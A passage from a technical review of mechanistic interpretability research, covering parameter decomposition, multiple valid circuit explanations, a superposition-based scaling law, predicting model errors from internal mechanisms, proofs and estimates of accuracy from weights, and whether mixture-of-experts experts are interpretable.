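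$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here the layer needs both components for French text and both for code. If French and code rarely occur together, the original pair better meets the requirement to use few components.

The requirement about switching off any combination is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose somebody adds a duplicate of the French component and another component that exactly cancels the duplicate, so the total is still correct. They then mark only one copy as necessary for French text. With everything else off, the output is the correct (2, 1). But with the duplicate on and the cancelling component off, the output is (4, 2), so this decomposition fails. The same test rules out a decomposition that memorises the right output for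 every training example.

Each component in the example reads along one direction and writes along another, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Earlier work used components as large as the whole network, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) switched to rank-one components because the large ones took far too much computation. A matrix can have more rank-one components than it has rows or columns, so these components can represent computations in superposition.

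For a real model, Bushnaq and colleagues train the components together with an auxiliary network. For each token, this network estimates the importance $g$ of every component on a scale from 0 to 1. They then set each component to some level between $g$ and 1. A component with importance 1 has to stay fully on, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere from off to on. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{few}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rare}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}}$$

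where the $\beta$s set the balance between five penalties:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}$ measures how much the model's predictions change under the most damaging levels that a search can find.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ measures the same change under random levels.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{few}}$ grows with the total importance of the components on each token.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rare}}$ penalises a component more heavily the more often the model needs it.
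- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}}$ measures the part of the original weights that the components fail to cover. The researchers keep this part as an extra component that the model should never need.

The penalty for frequent use encourages training to put unrelated functions in separate components. If one component is fully necessary on 100 tokens, the penalty is proportional to 100 × log₂(101), or about 666. If two components are each fully necessary on 50 of those tokens instead, that figure falls to 2 × 50 × log₂(51), or about 567.

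Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They supplied 38,912 components. The model used about 10,000 of these overall and an average of 205 per token. Many have recognisable roles. For instance, one responds to the word "it", and several respond to opening brackets. In the attention layers, most components extend across several heads. Researchers usually explain attention to the preceding token as the work of a single head, but in this model one pair of components produces it across several heads.

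They also tested for splitting by supplying between half and four times as many components. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They ran a similar test on transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate what a layer computes. Transcoders used nearly all the extra entries when given larger dictionaries. This is the best evidence so far that components avoid splitting, one of the main faults of autoencoder features.

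The decomposition is still far from complete. With only the important components switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training, though a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries did about as badly when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4.

A more serious weakness is that the components pass the any-combination test only when the search for damaging combinations is short. The divergence from the original predictions, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant components completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because a long search can add up tiny effects that never matter in practice. But they don't know how much robustness is enough, and the argument against splitting depends on having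 enough.

### Larger models

As of July 2026, that four-layer model was still the largest anyone had fully decomposed. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computing resources required by decomposing only what a model needs for chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. They tested this on a 12-layer model with two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 components. When they swapped the write directions within each of two pairs of components, the model completed each line with the other's abbreviation, and its predictions elsewhere barely changed. The swap is a demanding test because the decomposition isn't trained to make it work. However, they acknowledge that a short memorised phrase is an easy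 target.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, moved to much larger models by relaxing the requirements. They trained each component to reproduce what a single weight matrix does, and tied it to a feature of the kind a sparse autoencoder finds. They didn't require the components to add up to the original weights or to survive arbitrary combinations of removals. To test interpretability, they gave a language model five pieces of text, four of which activated the same component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Their components scored 62% on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B and 57% on one from Qwen-3-8B, while the method of Bushnaq and colleagues scored 20% and 22% on the same matrices.

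| Work | Model | Extent of the decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Four layers, 67 million parameters | All 24 matrices inside the layers |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | 12 layers, 85 million parameters without embeddings | Only what two prompts need |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | All 72 matrices, with looser requirements |
| Cao and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B | One matrix in each, with looser requirements |

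A team comparing its own method with a rival may not find the rival's best settings, so the older method might do better if someone else tuned it. Still, the only version that works on models with billions of parameters drops the requirements that were meant to rule out splitting, and it relies on features again. This somewhat supports Shai's doubt that decomposing weights is so different from decomposing activations.

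It is also unclear whether the components are the network's own parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when researchers decomposed the four-layer model twice from different random starting points, the best-matching directions had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Vigouroux and Sharkey's own decompositions of the two Python prompts agreed much more closely. Different starting points can produce different components for several reasons, but a basic unit should not depend much on the starting point.

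### Are experts a coarse version of the same thing?

A reader of the early work on parameter decomposition asked whether a mixture-of-experts model is an extremely coarse example of it, with each expert as one component. The experts' weights together make up the layer, and each token uses only a few experts. But the comparison seems to leave out the requirement that components be simple, because a single expert can be very complex.

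One of the method's developers partly agreed, and even argued that experts are simple, since describing one takes far fewer numbers than describing the whole network. But he objected that engineers fix an expert's size in advance, whereas a component can be anything from a lookup for one fact to a large module. He also argued that researchers can switch on all of a network's components at once with little effect on the result, but running every expert on every token would probably break the model.

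The second objection is stronger. In the French and code example, the code component does nothing on French text because its weights don't respond to that input. An unselected expert does nothing because the router never runs it, even though it might produce a large output if it ran. To explain why an expert didn't run, a researcher must therefore explain the router too. The two approaches can still be combined. Bushnaq and colleagues say their method works on any architecture, so researchers could use it to divide the weights inside each expert.

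### One network, many explanations

Even if researchers agreed on a unit, they might find several explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These procedures give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

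The researchers found 85 circuits within the network that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent assignments of logical operations to its neurons, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also worked in the other direction, choosing two procedures and searching for places where the network might carry them out. Both procedures fitted perfectly, and together they had 159 possible placements. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. That number fell when the researchers trained networks on several tasks at once, perhaps because less of the network was spare.

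Later work suggests that large language models have this problem too, although doing many tasks might have prevented it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". They searched for a subnetwork that picks the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both picked the right name every time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also finds that circuits are not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

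Chen and colleagues conclude that a model normally contains many mechanisms for the same task, but their results could be read differently. Removing the first subnetwork leaves over 90% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to about 46%. The second subnetwork may depend on the 96 shared connections, or it may work only when the rest of the network is switched off. In that case, the weights could carry out its computation, but the model may not do so when it runs normally.

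Yavuz's experiments with *The Lion King* and similar riddles avoid part of this problem because the rest of the network keeps running. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer was "Simba", into the two-step riddle. Across three small models, this changed which answer the model preferred in 28 of 32 riddles. Far fewer neurons were often enough, and sometimes only one was needed. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

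Circuits can also change substantially when researchers use different examples of the same behaviour, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026). *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuit evidence doesn't hold up under reasonable changes in the analysis, and that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 small networks that all solve a task perfectly, but the smallest circuit has two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one. This variation is evidence against the strong form of universality in *Zoom In*.

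Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network made the same predictions for every input and every intervention, we could use whichever was more convenient. But if their predictions match only on the cases that researchers have tested, they may differ on the rare case that a safety researcher wants to predict.

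Researchers therefore need grounds for preferring one explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two published accounts of the same model that appeared valid but contradicted each other. They suggest criteria from the philosophy of science, giving most weight to whether an explanation is simple, is hard to modify without making it worse, and predicts data that weren't used to form it. Simplicity alone often won't settle the choice, because the explanation with the fewest parts may not be the shortest. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

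Some disagreement about parts may also disappear at the level of the algorithm, because models can apparently share an algorithm even when their sizes and individual parts differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They vary the parts of each model that don't affect the task, then check whether the two models' representations remain distinguishable. On the task with John and Mary, the average score was 0.73 within one family of models and 0.92 within another, but only 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found that models in the same family used the same kind of circuit and that the two families differed.

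### Rules for inferring mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues propose that researchers treat the basic unit as a hypothesis instead of choosing it in advance. Under their proposal, a researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the information is still there without that neuron, and one who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of those neurons would be enough.

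This is one of five principles, which all rest on a warning that results depend on how researchers measure them. The others separate claims that researchers often run together:

- Information that a network represents may play no part in its computation. Language models can encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task.
- Showing that a part matters doesn't show what it does. Yavuz's neurons for capital cities are a good example.
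- Knowing what each part does still leaves open how the parts depend on one another.
- An explanation should be tested under new conditions, to find out which aspects of it stay the same.

Some of their best examples come from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's singing, but if researchers permanently destroy the region, the singing recovers. The brief experiment alone would exaggerate the region's role, because silencing it also disturbs the areas it connects to. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of a motor area recovers quickly after researchers silence it, but not if they silence both halves together. Researchers had to compare the two experiments to tell that each half can maintain the plan and restore the other.

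Hu and colleagues don't test their principles on a new problem, and following the principles would make interpretability studies slower. The principles could still help with the dispute over units, because researchers who look for what stays the same can end up with a different unit from the one they started with. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model often learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces, or groups of directions. If this holds widely, the stable unit may be larger than a single direction, and the individual features that researchers have been naming may partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

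## Do findings about small parts predict anything?

If researchers could regularly use an account of a network's small parts to predict what they would later observe, they would have good reason to trust it, even while they disagreed about what the basic unit is. The case for a microscopic theory depends on such successful predictions.

A correct prediction is weaker evidence for an explanation if the researchers already knew the result when they built the explanation, or if a simpler method that uses no information about the network's internals predicts the result equally well. For example, a correct forecast of a large model's average error is weak evidence for a theory of features if a scaling law fitted to small models gives the same number.

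The answer also depends on whether researchers are predicting how training goes in general (such as when an ability appears or how quickly error falls as models grow) or what one finished model will do on new inputs.

### When abilities appear

In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained transformers of many sizes and examined copies saved during training. They measured how much better each model predicted tokens late in a text than tokens near the start, which shows how well it uses earlier text. In models with at least two layers, this ability improved abruptly early in training, and induction heads formed during the same short period. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, had no abrupt improvement. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each attention head could also use information about the preceding token, which makes induction heads possible in a single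 layer. With this change, one-layer models also improved abruptly, and deeper models did so earlier than before.

The researchers used the account of the mechanism to decide what to change and to predict the result in advance. A curve of average error would not have suggested the experiment. The evidence was weaker for larger models, where the researchers mostly had only the coincidence in timing.

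A 2023 study by Neel Nanda and colleagues explained a stranger jump in performance. They trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. It soon memorised its training examples but kept getting new ones wrong until, much later, it suddenly began to get them right. The researchers worked out the wave-based algorithm that the finished network used, then measured how much of it was in place at each earlier stage. The algorithm had been building up steadily while the network was still getting new examples wrong.

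The researchers had to study the finished network to learn what to measure, so they explained this jump after it had happened. Someone who trained another network on the same task could use their measure as an early warning. Such a warning would be much harder to get for an ability that nobody has yet reverse-engineered, which is the case that matters most for safety.

Also in 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that all learning is made of such jumps. In their account, a network learns discrete skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. If there are enough skills and their frequencies fall off in a regular way, the many small jumps add up to the smooth curve of a scaling law. The proposal connects small units to a law of the whole network, but the curve's slope depends heavily on how often each skill occurs in the data.

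### A scaling law from overlapping features

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived a slope that depends much less on the data. They started by assuming that language models represent more things than they have dimensions, and that some of those things are much more common than others.

They tested the consequences in a toy network that receives $n$ features, compresses them into $m$ dimensions, and tries to recover them. If $x$ is the list of feature strengths, the network computes

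$$h = W^\top x, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

and its loss is the average squared difference between $y$ and $x$. Row $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. By changing a training setting that shrinks or grows the weights, Liu and colleagues could make superposition weak or strong without changing the data.

When superposition is weak, the network stores roughly the $m$ most common features and ignores the rest, so the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, then

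$$L \propto \frac{1}{m^{\alpha - 1}}$$

This matches the result of the discrete-skills proposal. If $\alpha$ were 1.2, doubling the width $m$ would reduce the loss by only about 13%. If the frequencies followed another pattern, the loss might not follow a power law.

When superposition is strong, the network stores all the features and the loss comes from interference. Suppose only feature $j$ is present, at strength 1. The read-out for feature $i$ should be zero, but it receives a contribution of about $W_i \cdot W_j$, the overlap between the two directions. The squared error is therefore about $(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$, and the loss depends on how small the overlaps can be. For $\nu$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, geometry sets a minimum for the largest overlap:

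$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

With three features in two dimensions, the formula gives 0.5, which is the size of the overlap between the directions for French, code and dates in the earlier example. When there are many more features than dimensions, the minimum is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$, and its square is close to $1/m$. For 50,000 features, it is about 0.031 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.015 in 4,000, so a network four times as wide has about a quarter of the squared overlap. The prediction is

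$$L \propto \frac{1}{m}$$

In the toy network, this held for several quite different patterns of feature frequency. It failed when a few features were much more common than the rest, partly because only about $m^2/2$ directions can keep their overlaps this small. Over the whole range, the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha - 1)$. Liu and colleagues can explain both extremes, but they found the rule by experiment and can't predict exactly where one case ends and the other begins.

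To apply this to real models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They examined the matrix that converts the last vector into token scores in four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Token frequencies had an $\alpha$ close to 1, and the average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. They then fitted the models' errors to

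$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on model size. The fitted exponent $\alpha_m$ was 0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04. The published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implies 0.88, with an uncertainty of 0.06. An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the reducible error, where the theory predicts 50%.

The fit is strong evidence against weak superposition, which would give an exponent near zero for these token frequencies. It doesn't match the theory perfectly, since the fitted exponent of 0.91 is more than two of its stated uncertainties below the predicted value of 1. The toy network also leaves out the attention and feed-forward layers. Liu and colleagues argue that the error from those layers should fall at a similar rate if a model's depth and width are well balanced, but they have no formula for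 it.

Developers knew the Chinchilla law years before anyone derived its exponent in this way, and they can forecast error just as well by fitting a curve. The derivation does make some new predictions. Training methods that encourage superposition should let smaller models match larger ones, and widening models should become an inefficient way to improve them. Liu and colleagues point to an existing architecture, nGPT, which keeps its vectors at length 1 and trains faster, but its faster training was already known when they interpreted it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites their group's follow-ups on the law's coefficients and on how error falls with depth.

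This is probably the best link so far between an idea about small parts and a law of whole networks. But the derivation uses the average overlap of thousands of directions, without identifying what any particular feature means or does, so it has as much in common with learning mechanics as with the study of circuits.

### What explanations can add to running the model

The easiest way to find out what a model will do on one prompt is to run it, so knowledge of the model's parts has to help with harder tasks. These include predicting the effect of changing its activations, recognising a wrong answer when nobody knows the right one, and estimating how often a behaviour occurs across more inputs than anyone could run.

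DeepMind's *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) was an early test of this in a large model, Chinchilla. It examined how the model finds the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified the answer's text. Existing techniques worked at this scale. The researchers found a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers that produce the letter, and could use far fewer dimensions to describe what some of the heads do without harming performance. The heads seemed partly to use a feature for an item's place in a list, such as "third item".

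With ordinary labels, the third option is always C, so a head that tracks position and a head that tracks the letter would behave alike. The researchers told these apart by giving the options random labels, and found that their explanation was only partial. They had formed it before this test, so the result is a fair measure of how well it predicted new behaviour. To find out only whether Chinchilla could still answer the questions, they could have asked them with the new labels.

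In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced a more general method. It uses a "replacement model", in which a cross-layer transcoder imitates the original model's feed-forward layers. For a single prompt, the researchers draw a graph of the active features and how much each contributes to later features and to the output. They developed the method on an 18-layer language model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

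When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. If the model worked out the state first, replacing the Texas features with California ones should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. The researchers made the graph after the model had given its original answer, but it helped them predict what this change would do. Somebody who saw only the model's outputs could not have known which activations to change.

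But the researchers got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They also chose the prompts themselves, so the rate may differ for the prompts that users send. For now, the method is better for generating hypotheses about individual answers than for predicting what a model will do in general, and researchers can't use it to anticipate problems with prompts they haven't traced.

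### Detecting mistakes in unfamiliar settings

The clearest evidence that internal mechanisms can predict behaviour on new inputs comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether a mechanism found on familiar inputs could tell them when the same model would be wrong on unfamiliar ones. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and five tasks:

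- completing sentences such as the one about John, Mary and the drink
- judging whether a price lies between two limits
- recalling facts about things such as cities
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction to act as if it had forgotten Harry Potter

For each task, they started with a simple description of the steps that others had proposed and checked. In the sentence about John and Mary, the model has to compute whether the right name came first or second, then output the name in that position. They then used a search to find the group of directions in the residual stream that encodes that position. They could check the result by copying the activations along those directions from one sentence to another and seeing whether the answer changed as expected.

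Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same kind of swap to assess a new answer. Suppose the model has completed an unfamiliar sentence whose right answer is the second name. The researchers copy the position activations from that run into runs on several sentences they know the model handles correctly. If the model then gives the second name in those sentences, it has probably computed the position correctly, and they predict that its answer to the unfamiliar sentence was right. If the outputs are inconsistent, they predict a mistake.

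The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave its own answer. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to separate right answers from wrong ones, without any account of the mechanism.

They scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On familiar inputs, the plain probe scored 0.96 on prices, compared with 0.91 for counterfactual simulation, and confidence was slightly better on the exam questions. When they changed something irrelevant to the task, the order mostly reversed, as these results for four of the ten changes show. The confidence column gives the best of four versions.

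| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Plain probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices, in another currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Facts, with different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

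Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten changes. The researchers had located the mechanisms using only familiar inputs and made their predictions without knowing which new answers were right, so these were real forecasts of the model's mistakes. The microscopic approach needs to outperform methods that ignore the mechanism, and in most cases those methods did noticeably worse.

However, the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not what the answer will be, and it requires many extra runs of the model. Those runs could instead be used to ask the same question in several wordings and check whether the answers agree. That check would be a stronger baseline than a single confidence score, but it isn't among the four methods in the main comparison.

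The advantage is also smaller when researchers know less about the mechanism. The exam questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except their format, so the description of the steps covers only a small part of what the model must do.

Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted mistakes poorly. Swapping them reliably changed the model's answer, but the model probably computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. To predict errors, researchers have to find a step that tends to fail when the model answers incorrectly.

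The researchers also needed less detail than a microscopic theory would supply. "Which name came first" is a single variable that occupies many directions. They had to identify and locate it, but they didn't trace the neurons or weights that compute it. The result therefore supports looking inside networks more than it supports starting with their smallest parts.

### Proofs about every input

A stricter test is whether an explanation can guarantee a network's performance rather than just predict it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows how to convert an explanation of a network into a proof that its accuracy is at least some number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the result as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns this lower bound. The best explanations give a high bound with little computation.

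The 2024 study used transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, trained to output the largest of $K$ numbers. Someone who doesn't understand how such a network works would have to run every input to prove its accuracy. With four numbers and a vocabulary of 64, that means 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. A researcher who knows that the attention layer attends mostly to the largest number can cover many inputs at once, by proving that the layer attends more to larger numbers and then that it copies the number it attends to.

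More understanding allowed shorter proofs, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds. The researchers could therefore use the bounds to grade explanations, which would help when too many explanations fit.

The main obstacle was the part of the weights left unexplained. Suppose it produces 100 small errors of up to 0.1 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1. A proof has to allow for them all having the same sign, which gives a total of 10 and can make the bound useless. The researchers called these compounding structureless errors and suggested replacing worst-case bounds with estimates that are right for typical errors.

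A proof covers inputs that nobody has run, so it is a prediction. On networks this small, though, a computer can run all the inputs and get the exact accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the approach for judging any explanation of a mechanism and cite later studies that use it. The guarantee would be most valuable for large models, where researchers can't run every input, but the leftover errors are also likely to be much worse there.

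### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC wants to match or beat random testing with calculations from a model's weights, and has taken up the idea of typical-case estimates to do this. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the interest in rare events. Suppose developers have a detector that scores how catastrophic each output would be, and want to train a model to keep the average score low. If the model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, they would need about a billion random inputs to see it happen once.

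In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large networks completely. ARC's researchers had worked hardest on the networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and described three of them, with 10, 32 and 432 parameters.

The 10-parameter network takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its answer depends on the sign of $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. In some regions of the input space, the sizes of $a_0$ and $a_1$ guarantee the right answer. In two others, the network's accuracy depends on how close $a_0$ and $a_1$ are to being equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two inputs are almost the same. The researchers used the geometry to calculate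 an error rate of 1 in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the rate as well.

ARC also judges whether an explanation is complete by counting the coincidences it relies on. It counts them in bits, where one bit is as surprising as a coin landing heads. For the smallest network, the signs and sizes of certain weights account for 14 bits, four comparisons between coefficients for 4, and the two near-equalities for 11 each, for a total of 40. Training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of selection to find weights that make the network so accurate. If so, the explanation leaves nothing surprising about the network's success.

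Even the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5% of the time, has too many regions to check one by one in a satisfying way. The researchers roughly matched random testing by using approximate symmetries, and they think they more or less understand the network.

The researchers could not calculate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights. The network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found that one of its 16 neurons approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and that several others compute similar quantities. They used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons have dense connections and don't correspond to anything in the hand-built one. Readers who took up the challenge described more of the trained network's behaviour, mostly by observing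 its activations, but did not calculate its accuracy from the weights.

The researchers found real features in this network and gave convincing accounts of what they compute, but could not predict its accuracy as well as someone who tested it on random lists. They succeeded with some of the parts but not with the whole, as critics of premise 4 would expect.

AI systems may eventually do this work better than people. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave language models 42 tasks that involve reading or changing another network's weights. The best models could read small networks and write working control programs as weights without running them. They could not yet repair language models this way, or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall.

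However, correct answers don't show that a model has traced the computation. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a language model that had to read a network's weights without running code or the network. The model mostly combined small local calculations with general expectations about what such networks do. The same caution applies to successful edits. In earlier work, a language model raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of Qwen's weights. But an editor that can try many changes and keep the best doesn't need to predict what any of them will do.

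### Networks before training

ARC decided to begin with an easier case, networks whose weights are still random, and look for methods that also work after training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated the average output of such networks with only feed-forward layers.

If the input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron's average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. This formula needs no sample inputs, whereas an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. Wu and colleagues extend this approach to whole networks by passing a description of the distribution from layer to layer. The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants give the average of each activation, second-order cumulants describe how activations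 vary together, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method keeps more cumulants when more accuracy is needed.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small target errors, the best version is faster than random sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that it still often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code. It did especially well on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as $N$ random samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%.

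Here the prediction comes entirely before the observation and beats a method that ignores the internals. But an untrained network has no learned features or circuits. The method works because random weights have regular statistics, and ARC expects that in trained networks particular departures from a bell curve will matter much more. The method would need a way to identify which departures to track, and to update that selection at each step of training.

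Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as layers are added, and started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve them. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling. Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks half as deep and four times as wide to give ARC's kind of method a better chance.

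*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's summary written partly with a language model, reports that one team's estimator reduced the error of a version of ARC's method by 77% at the last layer. The estimator's error was still about eight times that of sampling with carefully spaced inputs. The team also used a calculation of how activations behave up to the ninth layer to correct sampling results, which reduced the error by about 18% on average and helped on 34 of 50 networks. Many of the leading samplers also made some use of the networks' internals, saving computation by skipping neurons that a short trial run had shown to be inactive.

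## Are the experts in mixture-of-experts models understandable modules?

Researchers have been unable to fully explain even networks with a few hundred parameters, so it would help a great deal if people could describe what the experts in large models do. In 2025 and 2026, several groups studied the same few open-weight models and reached conflicting conclusions. One found that most experts perform a task a person can name, another that routing only reflects how a model's activations are arranged, and a third that a typical expert handles unrelated topics. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups measured different things.

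### Less superposition in toy models

The case that experts are understandable modules began with very small networks. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built a mixture-of-experts version of the toy network that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. Each expert is trained to compress a list of features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct it, and a router chooses which experts to run. Features that go to different experts can't interfere with each other. In the earlier example, French, code and dates had to share two neurons. A router that sent French text to a separate expert would leave one neuron each for code and dates.

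They measured superposition by the number of features stored per dimension, where a figure above one means that features overlap. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, a dense network stored the most features per dimension. Splitting the 20 dimensions among four, ten or 20 experts brought the figure closer to one with each increase in experts. The dense network also recovered the features more accurately, though its lead shrank as the number of experts grew.

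This comparison kept the share of active experts between 20% and 25%, so it is better evidence about the effect of having many experts than about the effect of sparser routing. Smaller tests, with one active expert out of up to three, varied this share and had results in the same direction. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features barely overlap, which doesn't guarantee that each feature has its own neuron.

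Even in these toy networks, experts did not reliably specialise cleanly. When the routers started from ordinary random weights, 461 of 1,000 experts stored no feature cleanly. An expert with exactly one clean feature processed about 67% of the inputs that contained only that feature, but 18% of those that also contained other features. It processed 10% of inputs overall. Real text nearly always contains many features at once, so the 18% figure is probably the better guide to how experts handle it.

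### Probes limited to a few neurons

Herbst and colleagues asked whether the neurons of real experts are less polysemantic than those of dense models. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX superscripts, loops in code and words in capitals. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They then chose the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between the two halves and trained a probe on only those neurons, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 64. If one neuron detects a concept as well as 64 do, the network hasn't spread that concept over many neurons.

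They scored the probes by a measure called F1. It combines precision $P$, the share of flagged tokens that really have the concept, with recall $R$, the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

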